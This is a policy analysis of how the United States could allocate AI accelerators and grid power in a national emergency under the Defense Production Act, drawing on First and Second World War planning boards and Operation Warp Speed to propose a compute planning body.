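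The security argument for the order is good, because remote access to grid equipment could let an attacker cause the emergency in the first place. But in the short run the order works against the April determination, since it could shrink the supply of equipment that the president has called dangerously scarce. In a crisis, officials might have to license equipment they would otherwise reject.

### Data centres beside the metal plants

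The conflict over power is sharpest in PJM's region, which serves 67 million people and where developers plan 48.5 GW of data-centre capacity. This equals roughly 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025, according to Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*. The same region holds much of the industry that a war would depend on. Sofi cites estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies of its share of American capacity:

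| Product | PJM region's share of US capacity |
|---|---|
| Titanium | 55% |
| Aluminium | 50% |
| Steel | 31% |
| Semiconductor fabrication | 12% |

In the centre's scenario of mobilisation for war with a major power, munitions and drones account for roughly 60% of the extra energy that defence factories would need. So the government might want the same grid to power more compute for the armed forces and more metal production for their weapons at the same time.

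That grid has little spare capacity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, expected PJM to have 26% more supply than demand in summer 2026, but only 3.8% more in extreme conditions, or about 6 GW on a peak of about 160 GW. If no new power stations were built, an eighth of the planned data centres running at full power would use all 6 GW.

Not all 48.5 GW will arrive. Developers sometimes ask several utilities for the same connection before they choose a site, so forecasts can count one project more than once. Data centres also average less than their full capacity. Even so, PJM has already fallen short of its target for spare capacity. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM planned an emergency auction to buy power supplies between 30 September and 21 October, but FERC only partly approved the plan because of concerns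 about who would pay. FERC suspended the auction's timetable for five months.

In an electricity shortage, it would usually be better to cut power to a data centre than to an aluminium smelter, unless the data centre was running air-defence software or something just as urgent. The molten metal in a smelter can solidify if the power is off for more than a few hours, and restarting the plant can take months, whereas a training run can resume from a checkpoint.

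The rules for rated orders would not settle such a case. Among orders of the same rank, they give priority to the one with the earlier delivery date, which works for shipments of parts but not for a continuous flow of electricity, so an official would have to choose between the orders. The Energy Department could probably do so under Title I, but it would be telling a local utility how to treat its retail customers, which FERC has just said PJM may not do.

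### Why states can say no

An emergency finding in Washington does little to change a state's decision, as New York shows. Less than three months after the April determinations declared grid and energy projects essential to national defence, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. Sofi reports that Hochul wanted to protect New Yorkers from paying for power lines and other infrastructure for large users that might never fully materialise.

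Data centres that exist only in a forecast can raise today's bills, because power companies in PJM's region sell their capacity up to three years ahead. The market's independent monitor estimated that the 2027/28 auction cost about $16.4 billion and would have cost $6.5 billion less without data centres in the forecast. Nearly all of that difference came from data centres that were not yet operating. The estimate assumes that the supply of power would otherwise have been the same.

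In March, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Sofi argues that the pledge cannot settle how costs fall on households, because no institution controls both wholesale markets and retail rates.

A section 303 determination does not replace a state permit or set a retail price. The moratorium applies only to new sites, so it would matter little in the first months of an emergency. It would matter more in a war lasting several years, when the government might want a large data centre in upstate New York near cheap hydroelectric power.

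The federal government could build on its own land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and new power stations. A federal site gives Washington more control over the land and some of the permits, but a project there still needs transformers, turbines and usually a connection to the local utility.

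## How did earlier planning boards divide scarce supplies?

In a long emergency, a government could run short of accelerators, memory and electricity at once. Rated orders would not determine how much each buyer should get. Governments had the same problem with ships in the First World War and metals in the Second, so they set up planning bodies, central staffs that compared total needs with total supply and divided what was available.

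### Four officials and the Allies' ships

By autumn 1917 the world had lost merchant ships able to carry 17 million tons, mostly to German submarines, and shipyards had replaced less than half of them. Britain, France and Italy all depended on imported food, but Britain owned most of the ships. In 1915 and 1916 about 600 large British ships were working for France and Italy. The French and Italians got more by sending missions to London whenever a shortage became desperate.

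Salter (1921) writes in *Allied Shipping Control* that nobody could weigh French or Italian needs against British ones because the governments had not fully surveyed their own needs. Salter directed the requisitioning of British ships and chaired the body that replaced this system, so he knew it well but was not neutral.

The Allies tried a joint shipping committee in January 1917, and it failed. Its members were neither ministers who could commit their governments nor the officials who assigned the ships. Later that year some delegates proposed a board with full power over a common fleet. The Allies rejected it because no country wanted to be outvoted on the use of ships that carried its food and army supplies.

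The Allies created the Allied Maritime Transport Council, a group of ministers that met only four times before the armistice. Between meetings, the Allied Maritime Transport Executive ran the work from London with a small staff. Its four members, one each from Britain, France, Italy and the United States, were chosen for their influence at home, and most could get their own ministries to act.

The Executive gave direct orders to only about 500,000 tons of chartered neutral shipping, and each government kept control of its own fleet. But almost every import programme needed ships, and France and Italy did not have enough, so a ministry that wanted help had to show its figures to the other countries.

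In March 1918, the Executive first compared needs with shipping and found that the Allies wanted to import 10 million tons more than their ships could carry. A month later the gap was still 8.5 million tons, because new military demands appeared as officials cut old ones. The Council then extended a method that the Allies already used for wheat. Specialists from the four countries met in a committee for each commodity, compared their countries' needs, and cut them so that each country would bear similar hardship. Eventually, 20 of these committees covered goods from sugar to steel.

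In September the committees received a common measure for judging their requests. Every 5,000 tons they cut from an import programme would allow 1,000 more American soldiers to come to France. Wool and timber specialists, who could not easily compare their needs directly, could now weigh each request against the number of extra soldiers.

Sharing information also helped the Allies use their ships better. Italy was using fast passenger liners to carry food while Britain and America were carrying troops in less suitable vessels, so the Executive arranged a swap. Italy's coal imports had averaged about 440,000 tons a month in 1917. The Executive agreed on a minimum of 600,000 tons a month, and in the first full month Italy was sent 625,000. Part of the coal came by rail from French mines, and Britain replaced it by sending coal to France, which was a shorter sea journey than sending it to Italy.

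The Belgian relief programme shows why someone had to be responsible for keeping a promise of ships. In December 1917 an Allied conference guaranteed ships to feed occupied Belgium and northern France, but no government agreed to provide them. By April the food supply for about 9.6 million people was in danger. The Council then added the food to the wheat programme and told the Executive to find the extra ships. Salter reports only a small shortfall for the rest of the year.

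The Executive had most influence over wheat and least over goods such as wool. It lost influence when ships stopped being the main constraint. For example, it tried to send France more coal, but French ports could not unload it. A planning body that controlled accelerators would have the same difficulty if electricity became the main constraint. Salter acknowledges that the system's hardest test would have come in spring 1919, if the war had continued.

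### Four American boards in twenty months

American military planners learned from the disorder of 1917 that they needed a central agency, and in the 1930s they proposed a single body to run the war economy, but only after a declaration of war. President Roosevelt rejected the final version of their plan in 1939. According to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history of industrial conversion, he did not want to give up control of the economy or take the political blame for imposing controls in peacetime. He built up a central agency in stages instead.

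| Body | Created | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Advise, and on paper approve contracts | A single leader, and power over companies or the armed forces |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Plan production and negotiate with industry | For eight months, power to allocate materials to private industry |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Set shares for military, foreign and civilian use | Its own means of carrying out decisions |
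| War Production Board | January 1942 | Stop civilian production and divide materials | Control of military buying |

The Commission consisted mostly of business executives who worked for a dollar a year. They could not plan supplies properly because they struggled to get the army and navy to state their needs, and then struggled to work out how much steel or copper it would take to meet them. Even so, they helped launch a $9 billion expansion involving 531 manufacturers.

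The Office of Production Management had broad formal powers, but it did not see military needs early enough to turn them into production schedules. The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board brought the competing agencies together but relied on them to carry out its policies.

The War Production Board (WPB) had far more authority, because Congress gave the president broad powers after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Its chairman was Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. At its peak it employed roughly 20,000 people, but only a few of them decided how to divide the main materials.

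Nelson left buying to the armed forces, which already had the staff and contacts to do it. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, explains that this also meant giving them extensive power to issue priority ratings. The armed forces could therefore still add to demand for materials the WPB was trying to control.

### Persuading the car makers

The car industry shows how little the early boards could achieve by negotiation. Car makers used more steel and rubber than any other civilian industry in 1940, when only 8% of their workers were making defence goods. The companies had good commercial reasons to keep making cars, because sales were recovering after the Depression and defence work required new machines and factories that might be useless after the war.

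William Knudsen, who led the Office of Production Management, had been president of General Motors and knew the other car makers well. In April 1941 he asked the industry to cut production by 20% for six months, beginning in August. The companies agreed, but the cut was measured against their record output over the previous year, so they lost few sales. In the final deal, the three largest companies accepted cuts of 21.5%, medium-sized ones accepted 15%, and small ones were exempt.

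Another agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, thought this was too weak and announced a compulsory 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a dispute over who had authority, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43% from August 1941 to July 1942.

Knudsen had reason to be cautious, because his office did not know the country's total defence needs, and closing car plants before military contracts arrived would have left their workers unemployed. But during each month of delay, the plants used materials and machine tools that the armed forces would soon want.

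At its first meeting, in January 1942, the WPB ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By July an estimated 95% of the industry was on defence work, according to Wanek. The ban left companies without their main product, which gave them a stronger reason to seek military contracts than any of Knudsen's appeals had.

The order was only part of the cause. Pearl Harbor had changed public opinion and brought many military orders, and the government was paying for new plants. The industry also needed time to replace its tools. But legal authority clearly mattered, because the same companies had spent most of 1941 bargaining over how many cars they could still make.

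### How top priority stopped meaning much

The War Production Board inherited a system of priority ratings from the army and navy, but nothing limited the number of orders that could have the highest rating.

Suppose a factory can make 100 units. The government has given its top rating to orders for 80 units and its second-highest rating to orders for 60. The factory fills the top-rated orders first, which leaves 20 units for the other buyer. That buyer complains that its programme will fail, and officials raise its rating. Top-rated orders now total 140 units, but the factory can still make only 100.

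| Programme | Units ordered | Units received with two ratings | Units received with one rating, if shared evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 80 | 57 |
| Second | 60 | 20 | 43 |

The factory's output has not increased, and it can no longer use the rating to decide which orders to fill first. The more important programme has lost 23 units. In practice the factory might favour whoever ordered first, complained most or paid most promptly.

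The effect is worse for products with many parts. If a tank needs ten scarce parts from different factories, and each has a 71% chance of arriving on time, all ten will arrive on time only about 3% of the time. When one part is late, the other nine sit in a warehouse, using up metal that another programme needed.

American officials responded by creating more ratings. In 1941 they divided the top rating, A-1, into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. In 1942 they added AA ratings above these, and AAA for emergencies. Each new rating helped until too many orders had it. *Full Tide of War* reports that in the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and possibly hundreds of production lines stopped briefly when materials ran out, and conflicts between high military priorities threatened the whole programme. The present American system reduces this problem by using its top rating, DX, sparingly.

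### The dispute over what the economy could produce

The priority ratings were failing partly because the armed forces had ordered more than the country could make. A government study in late 1941 estimated that the economy could support defence spending of $40–45 billion in 1942. In January 1942 Roosevelt announced goals for aircraft, tanks, guns and ships that would cost $50–55 billion. For 1943 the armed forces asked for $110 billion.

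Nelson had a small planning committee to look for such problems. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, was a 33-year-old economist whom TIME magazine described as "an all-out expansionist" who had pushed for higher defence production before the war, so he was an unlikely person to tell the generals that they wanted too much. Simon Kuznets headed the committee's research section, according to the War Production Board's published minutes. He had helped develop national income measurement and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

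Kuznets estimated how much the whole economy could produce, subtracted what civilians needed, and compared the remainder with the armed forces' plans. He also checked whether there would be enough workers, materials and factories. Workers were a particular constraint because each new soldier left the labour force and also needed equipment. For example, if an economy could produce $150 billion of goods and services and civilians needed at least $70 billion, no more than $80 billion would be left for war. If the armed forces ordered $110 billion, factories would fail to deliver at least $30 billion of it. (These totals for the economy and civilians are invented.)

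Ordering too much does more than delay some deliveries. Builders might, for instance, use so much scarce steel on a new tank factory that too little is left to make tanks in it. Officials who cut the programme in advance can choose what to give up. If they don't, shortages will determine what goes unmade, and the country may end up with too many of one weapon and no ammunition for another.

In September 1942 the committee gave its findings to Nelson and to Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply. Somervell was furious and replied that the report should be hidden from thoughtful men. He doubted that estimates of national income could set a reliable limit on production, and he opposed the committee's proposal for a new council to consider strategy and production together. There was also a practical argument for high goals, since an industry with an easy target might not try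 hard enough.

HistoryNet reports that the armed forces and the WPB argued for two weeks before they compromised. The military accepted that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", so they could still exceed it slightly. Nelson agreed to a new system for dividing metals in which both civilians and soldiers would take part. After several revisions, the two sides cut the 1943 programme by about 27%, from $110 billion to about $80 billion.

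*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) traces a key decision about troop numbers to the dispute and to Kuznets and Nathan's analysis. An army that could not get enough weapons had less reason to recruit so many soldiers.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

An $80 billion limit would have had little effect if each service could still order as much steel as it liked. The WPB had already tried to control materials with the Production Requirements Plan of 1942, under which each manufacturer asked the board directly for its materials every quarter. The process was slow, and when a company with many products requested 1,000 tons of steel, the board could not easily tell how much would go into tanks and how much into trucks.

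Nelson announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a former investment banker who had joined the WPB from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, was its main architect. The Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, *Victory*, reported that officials had consulted the armed forces and companies that made and used the materials.

The plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminium. Most weapons needed at least one of these metals, so controlling them also limited total production. Other materials stayed under the priority system. Like the shipping officials of 1918, the WPB could influence thousands of products without deciding how many of each to make.

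The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) names seven claimant agencies, the departments that submitted needs on behalf of their programmes. They were the army, the navy, the Maritime Commission, a joint aircraft unit, the Lend-Lease office that supplied allies, the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply. The process had five steps:

1. The main contractor for each product listed the metal it required, including scrap and the metal in most parts from suppliers. It also said how many months before delivery it needed the metal.
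2. Each claimant agency used these lists to work out the needs of its whole programme, and submitted the total to the WPB.
3. The WPB's metal branches estimated supply. A Requirements Committee, with a member from each claimant agency and one from the State Department, considered the requests, and its chairman decided how much each agency would receive.
4. Each agency adjusted its programme to fit its allotment, then divided the metal among its main contractors.
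5. Each main contractor kept the metal it needed and passed the rest of its allotment to its suppliers, who could do the same for theirs.

Suppose a tank required 40 tons of steel and the army wanted 1,000 tanks a month. The army would ask for 40,000 tons. If the committee gave it 32,000 tons for tanks, the army could make 800, or make more by using some of the steel allotted for its trucks. If 10 of the 40 tons in each tank were in parts from suppliers, the maker of those 800 tanks would pass 8,000 tons of its allotment to the suppliers and keep 24,000.

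An agency could not hand out more metal than its allotment, and a contractor could not give its suppliers more than it had. The army could still favour tanks over trucks, but it had to choose between them instead of asking for a higher priority rating on both.

The lists of materials, or bills of materials, were essential but took a lot of work. A contractor had to collect figures from its suppliers and update them whenever a design change substantially altered the amount of metal needed. The WPB accepted summary lists first so that the process could continue while contractors finished the detailed ones. Many standard parts, such as electric motors, went into thousands of different products, and their manufacturers dealt with the WPB separately.

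The chairman's power to decide mattered because every member of the committee except the State Department's representative was asking for metal. Each could have blocked a cut to its own programme if decisions had required unanimity, and the largest users might have combined against civilians if decisions had been put to a vote. As chairman, Eberstadt could listen to all of them and then impose a division.

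### What the plan improved, and what it didn't

The new system took effect gradually during the second quarter of 1943 and applied fully from July. Wanek concludes that it brought the amount of metal promised to military and civilian users into line with the national supply, and that it probably saved the car industry from worse disruption. It also took much of the pressure off priority ratings, because a contractor needed an allotment of metal as well as a rating.

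Dividing the metal did not solve the shortage of parts. A factory could have all its steel and still lack valves or turbines. TIME described a fight in early 1943 over components for navy escort ships, aviation-fuel plants and synthetic-rubber plants. William Jeffers, whom Roosevelt had given special powers to run the rubber programme, got only 43.6% of what he wanted. *Full Tide of War* argues that appointing a "czar" for one commodity could disrupt the rest of the war economy, since that official had no reason to consider what other programmes needed. Because of the parts shortage, the WPB began to schedule the production of critical parts directly.

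The plan also did not settle who was in charge. Eberstadt had close ties to the military, and Charles Wilson, a former president of General Electric, was supposed to run production. In February 1943 Nelson moved several of Eberstadt's divisions to Wilson and then dismissed Eberstadt. The army and navy protested. Nelson said he was "fighting for my life" against their demands to abolish the WPB, according to the newspaper report *Production in U.S*. The plan survived Eberstadt's departure, which suggests that by then it depended more on its procedures than on him.

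Historians disagree about how much the plan contributed to American production. Many accounts give Eberstadt most of the credit, because his plan came after a year of shortages and before the highest output of the war. Others give more credit to Nathan and Kuznets, since no system for sharing metal could have worked if the armed forces had kept asking for far more than existed.

The best argument against giving the plan most of the credit is its timing. Wanek finds that production was already growing rapidly by the end of 1942, several months before the plan took effect. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, Hacker (2025) stresses America's existing industry, raw materials and the years it had to prepare. Most of the new munitions plants were running before the country entered the war. Even so, mobilisation took several years instead of the 18 months planners and industrialists had expected.

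These explanations are compatible. The large increase depended on factories and workers that the plan could not have created. The plan was useful once the economy neared its limits, when wasting a ton of copper meant that something else went unmade. It is hard to estimate how much waste the plan prevented, because the cut to the 1943 programme, the new factories and the scheduling of parts all helped at around the same time.

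The government used a Controlled Materials Plan again during the Korean War. Steel, copper and aluminium remained under allocation rules from 1953 to 1988, with nickel alloys added in 1958 (Federal Register, 1997). These rules are a partial exception to Baker's finding that the executive branch had hardly used its allocation power since Korea, because they served defence orders and did not divide the whole country's metal. In 1987 a Commerce Department study found that the rules had little relevance to defence needs or to industry's ability to meet them, and recommended that the department stop using them.

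## How could a small planning body for compute be designed?

A planning body for compute would allocate accelerators and electricity, much as the War Production Board's requirements committee allocated steel, copper and aluminium. Its job would be easier in one respect, because five companies own most of the compute and a few dozen officials could know every large supplier personally. But the stock of accelerators grows much faster than wartime steel capacity did, and because accelerators need power, every plan has to stay within the supply of both.

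The body would have six tasks: counting the supply, collecting claims, testing whether a plan is feasible, allocating, hearing appeals and closing down. Officials would have to settle how to do most of them before an emergency, since none can be improvised quickly.

### Counting the supply

Officials would need data on each large site, because a national total of compute would be of little use. They would need to know the number and type of accelerators, how many share one fast network, who controls the scheduler and how much power the site may draw. They would also want to know which customers have reserved capacity and which of those are hospitals.

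The president can already demand this information under section 705 of the DPA. In 2011 President Obama used it to obtain information from telecoms companies about their networks, including foreign-made equipment and software, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report by Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. The Commerce Department has carried out more than 75 surveys of American industries since 1986. In November 2026 it and the Defense Department announced another, a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on what is holding back 3D printing in defence production, Newsroom America reports.

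Schadlow finds it hard to connect these surveys to later action on the weaknesses they identified. A survey of compute would be more useful if officials had to use the answers in a yearly exercise, which would also expose the gaps.

At the present rate of growth, a three-month-old count would miss about a fifth of the machines now running, so quarterly reports from the largest owners would be worth the paperwork. Smaller cloud companies could report once a year.

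The main drawback of a complete list of the country's AI sites, with their power connections and military customers, is that it would be very valuable to a saboteur. Officials could leave the details with the companies and hold only totals, but they would then spend the first days of a crisis asking for the rest. For the few dozen largest sites, it is probably better for the government to hold the details and guard them well. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or breaching its confidentiality from $10,000 to $100,000. The higher fine would still be trivial for a hyperscaler, but not for an official who leaked the data.

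### Collecting claims

Each claimant agency would request compute for its users. The Defense Department would claim for the armed forces, the health department for hospitals and vaccine laboratories, and Homeland Security for the defenders of banks and power companies. Ordinary businesses would also need a claimant, most naturally the Commerce Department, or they would get only what the others left.

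An agency's claim for compute should specify the type of accelerator, the number of hours, whether the machines must share a network, and how much power they would draw. It should also explain what the agency would do with half the amount requested. The answer would show which part of the claim is essential, although the agency could still exaggerate.

The body could have an engineer make spot checks to discourage agencies from exaggerating their needs. This would probably work better than cutting the next month's share of any agency that left hours unused, because agencies would soon learn to run pointless jobs to protect their shares.

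Agencies also differ greatly in how well they can justify their claims. Schadlow reports that the health department had many problems using the DPA during the pandemic, and that agencies often failed to understand how to pass a priority rating down the supply chain. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA, which had a coordinating role, later acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff. The Defense Department, by contrast, places rated orders every day. Unless the planning body lent engineers to the weaker agencies, it would end up favouring the best-prepared claims over the most important ones.

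### A plan that fits one limit and breaks the other

Suppose a body controls a million accelerators for 30 days, or 720 million accelerator-hours, and grid operators limit the machines to 1,550 megawatts (MW) in total. All the numbers here are invented.

Defence, health and civilian users together claim 936 million accelerator-hours. Because their machines differ, each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts (kW) on defence work, which runs on the newest chips, 1.5 kW on civilian work and 1 kW on health work, including cooling and networks.

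| Claimant | Hours claimed (millions) | First plan: hours (millions) | First plan: power | Revised plan: hours (millions) | Revised plan: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 360 | 288 | 800 MW | 288 | 800 MW |
| Health | 144 | 108 | 150 MW | 108 | 150 MW |
| Civilian | 432 | 324 | 675 MW | 288 | 600 MW |
| Total | 936 | 720 | 1,625 MW | 684 | 1,550 MW |
| Limit | | 720 | 1,550 MW | 720 | 1,550 MW |

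The first plan uses exactly the accelerator-hours available, so a planner who checked only those would approve it. But it needs 75 MW more than the grid can supply. If no planner noticed, the grid operator would discover the shortfall on a hot evening and cut off whichever site was easiest to reach, possibly the one doing the health work.

The revised plan removes the 75 MW by switching off 50,000 civilian accelerators, which loses 36 million accelerator-hours. Taking the power from defence instead would have lost 27 million hours, and taking it from health would have lost 54 million. Defence would lose the fewest hours because its machines use the most electricity each, but they also do the most work per hour. The planner would therefore have to ask each claimant what it would lose for every megawatt it gave up, which is a different question from the one about accelerators.

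After the revision, 50,000 accelerators are idle. If another agency asked for them, the body would have to refuse, because electricity is now the only scarce resource. Officials who kept rationing accelerator-hours would be rationing the wrong thing, as Allied shipping officials found with French coal.

Other fixes may lose less computing time. If the grid is short of power for only four hours each evening, the planner could switch off the 50,000 machines just during those hours and lose 6 million accelerator-hours instead of 36 million. Operators can also cap the power each chip draws, which usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power use. A cap that cut total consumption by about 5% would let every claimant keep all its machines.

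The body would need to check for spare power on each regional grid, since spare power in Texas does not help a site in Virginia. It would need someone who knows the power system as much as someone who knows chips. The check also has to come before the body announces shares, because companies will start moving customers as soon as the shares are announced.

### Who decides, and who hears the appeals

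An advisory body could start work on the day the president asked for it. But departments could ignore its advice and go on placing rated orders for compute, and the ratings would soon stop showing which orders should come first, as happened in 1942.

A body with binding powers would need the president to delegate the DPA's allocation power to it. To set civilian shares, it would also need the two findings about scarcity and hardship. Government lawyers could draft the findings in advance, but companies might still challenge them. The body would have little recent practice to copy. Schadlow writes that FEMA used the allocation power during the pandemic to stop exports of protective equipment. That kept supplies in the country but did not divide them among users.

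A third option is to bind only the government. The president could order each department to keep its rated orders for compute within the accelerator-hours the body allotted to it. Because this would restrict only government buyers, it probably would not require a finding about the civilian market. It would prevent most of the inflation in ratings, but cloud companies would still have to choose between civilian customers, such as a hospital's software supplier and a start-up.

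The choice of department matters nearly as much:

- **Commerce** runs the priorities system and very probably has the Title I power over rented compute, but it would find it hard to refuse a request from the Defense Department.
- **Defense** has the most experience with rated orders and would usually be the largest claimant, so other agencies would doubt its fairness.
- **The White House** can end an argument between departments in an afternoon. Its staff changes with every president, though, and companies would suspect that allocations were rewards for political support.
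- **The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)**, which prepares the president's budget, makes no large claims of its own and knows what every department is spending. It has few engineers.

A permanent staff in Commerce with a chairman from OMB would combine the strengths of both agencies. But the staff would answer to both, so the president would have to state in writing that the chairman's decisions are final.

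Appeals take time that displaced customers don't have. Under the priorities regulation, a company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but it must obey the order while it waits. If the department refuses, the company normally has 45 days to appeal, and a 30-day allocation would be over by then.

A compute body would need to have appeals decided within about two days by someone who had no part in the original allocation. It would also need compute to give successful claimants. Holding back 5% of the hours would let it correct a mistake without taking machines from another claimant. This reserve would otherwise sit partly idle during a shortage, so until an appeal succeeded it could run batch jobs whose owners had agreed to stop them at short notice.

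### Staff and secondees

Perhaps 30 to 50 people could handle the six tasks for compute, as long as the agencies prepared their own claims and the cloud companies moved their own customers. The Allied Maritime Transport Executive had four members, and the War Production Board's thousands of employees mostly did work that cloud companies' schedulers now do automatically. H.R. 7688 would authorise $5 million a year for the officials who run the DPA Committee and the DPA Fund. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for 20 staff.

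The harder problem is finding staff who have run a cluster of 20,000 accelerators. Most people with that experience work for the companies whose machines the body would allocate. An engineer on loan from Google would see how much spare capacity Amazon had and who its customers were.

Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme of 2020, had a similar problem with conflicts of interest. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had run GSK's vaccines business and sat on Moderna's board. He left the board and sold his Moderna holdings, but kept about $10 million of GSK shares. Because he worked as a contractor, the ethics rules for federal employees did not apply to him in the usual way. In July 2020 the programme promised up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. Nobody appears to have shown that his shares influenced the award, but the arrangement was easy for critics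 in Congress to attack.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. AI engineers often receive much of their pay in shares, so this would rule out many of the best candidates. If the body required them to sell their shares, few would volunteer. It could bar them from decisions about their own employer, but with five large suppliers, a decision about one affects the other four. The most practical answer is to let seconded engineers advise on technical questions, such as whether a job can move to another type of chip, while permanent officials allocate computing hours.

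The DPA already provides for a pool of outside experts, the National Defense Executive Reserve, but according to Schadlow it has been dormant for decades. Agencies can also hire outsiders as special government employees, but only for up to 130 days a year. That is about six months of working days, which is enough for the first wave of a pandemic but too short for a long war.

H.R. 7688 would revive the reserve for "private persons with unique expertise", who would train before an emergency. The bill would also bar Title III money from going to any company in which the president, the vice-president, a member of the DPA Committee or one of their close relatives held at least 20% of a class of shares. This is a weak safeguard against conflicts of interest in a compute planning body, because hardly any official could own that much of a hyperscaler and the rule does not cover the reservists themselves.

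### Starting and stopping

The activation test should be strict enough to keep the body out of small emergencies. One possible test is whether the largest cloud companies have failed to meet essential claims on compute at ordinary commercial rates within a week. A pandemic response that needed 50,000 accelerators would rightly fall short of this test. A cut-off of Taiwanese chips would eventually meet it, but perhaps not for months, because existing machines would keep running. The president would therefore also need the power to activate the body when a loss of future supply is confirmed.

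A week is too long to wait in a large cyberattack, so the president should be able to activate the body at once for, say, 14 days, after which it would have to meet the ordinary test. The staff should not make this decision themselves, because they would have an interest in having work to do. The blueprint for the computing reserve also separated the decision to activate it from the work of its staff.

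Wartime bodies have sometimes closed promptly, but individual orders tend to stay in force longer. The War Production Board dissolved in November 1945, within three months of Japan's surrender. In spring 2021, by contrast, the US government still had priority ratings on supplies for vaccines that Americans were not receiving, while foreign manufacturers complained that they could not get filters and bags. The government lifted the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi that June.

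Each allocation needs its own expiry date, as well as an end date for the body. When an allocation expires, the machines return to their previous users unless the body renews the order. A 30-day term would force regular reviews, but some training runs last 90 days and would be worthless if they stopped after 30. The body could approve longer terms for named runs and publish how many it approved.

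Closing down would also require officials to delete government data from borrowed machines, agree the order in which displaced customers return, and account for the hours each agency used. The 2020 computing consortium could not provide such an account because it had never set up the records.

### Operation Warp Speed

The vaccine programme, which President Trump announced on 15 May 2020, shows how quickly two departments can act when they share a goal. Schadlow writes that the health and defence secretaries chaired its decision board together, and that the White House and other agencies took part. Below them, Slaoui handled the science and an army general, Gustave Perna, ran the operation. A chart from September 2020 listed about 90 leaders, roughly 60 of them from the Defense Department.

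The programme relied mainly on money. It promised to buy doses before regulators had approved them, so companies could build production lines during the trials. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the launch.

Rated orders had a supporting role. The Government Accountability Office reported in February 2021 that officials had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine makers by December. It found that the companies were also short of factory space and trained workers, which ratings could not fix. The Defense Department lent 16 staff to check quality at two plants until the companies could hire people, and officials sped up visas for foreign technicians installing equipment. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

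Giving vaccines priority delayed some other medicines. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned patients that its drug Tepezza, which treats an eye disease that can damage sight, would run short because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to give the production slots to COVID-19 vaccines. Supplies resumed the following spring, after regulators let Horizon make more of the drug in each batch. There appears to be no official total of such delays, so nobody knows how much other medicine the programme displaced. The harm was probably small compared with the lives that earlier vaccination saved, but the affected patients had no way to appeal.

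A compute body could copy Warp Speed's advance purchases, lent staff and direct line to two cabinet secretaries. Joint leadership would be harder to copy, because Warp Speed's two departments both wanted the same product as soon as possible. In a war over Taiwan, the Defense Department might want 400,000 accelerators that the health department also needed, and two chairmen with equal power could block each other. Warp Speed itself never had to weigh vaccines against the drug Tepezza, because the priority rating already put vaccine orders first at Catalent's factory.

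### The Defense Production Act Committee

The federal government already has a committee for coordinating use of the DPA, which Congress created in 2009 to advise the president. Its members come from 12 departments and four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security chairs it and has delegated that job to FEMA.

The committee does very little. The 2009 law required the president to appoint an executive director, but no president did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014. Congress also narrowed the committee's required reports from the whole Act to Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service. Schadlow calls the committee "essentially moribund" and thinks FEMA lacks the expertise to lead it.

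H.R. 7688 would give the committee some authority. The director of OMB would become its executive director and take over the president's job of coordinating priority orders. The national security adviser would chair the committee without a vote, and the treasury secretary would join as manager of the DPA Fund. Each agency that uses the Act would have to submit a yearly strategy, including the results of a tabletop exercise run by the committee, with the first due within 180 days. If an agency repeatedly failed to submit complete reports, the executive director could hold up its money from the DPA Fund.

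The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI and semiconductors. It would study how new technology affects national defence and how agencies could use it to close gaps in supply chains. The subcommittee could be a natural choice to run a survey of compute, though allocating machines would go far beyond its study role.

Even the stronger committee would do only part of a planning body's job. The changes would let its director coordinate the departments' priority orders and help them write a single set of rules for priorities and allocations, but none clearly lets the committee itself decide how much of a scarce supply each user receives. The director of OMB already has a very large job, so most of the work would fall to whatever staff the $5 million could pay for.

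Schadlow proposes a board that the Defense Department and OMB would co-chair, with Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury as members. It would set priorities, settle conflicts and publish quarterly scorecards. The board leaves out the health department because she designed it to strengthen the defence industry. A compute board with the same members would have nobody to argue for hospitals and vaccine laboratories, so it would need at least one more seat. Publishing scorecards would be good practice for any planning body, because the figures would embarrass agencies that inflated their claims.

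### Letting competitors plan together

Cloud companies know far more than officials about which computing jobs can move where, but competitors who share figures on spare capacity could use them to raise prices. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA would let them pool that knowledge with antitrust protection. CBS News reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the defence official behind the planned munitions agreement, told a think tank that his department sometimes needs the companies as a group to solve its problems.

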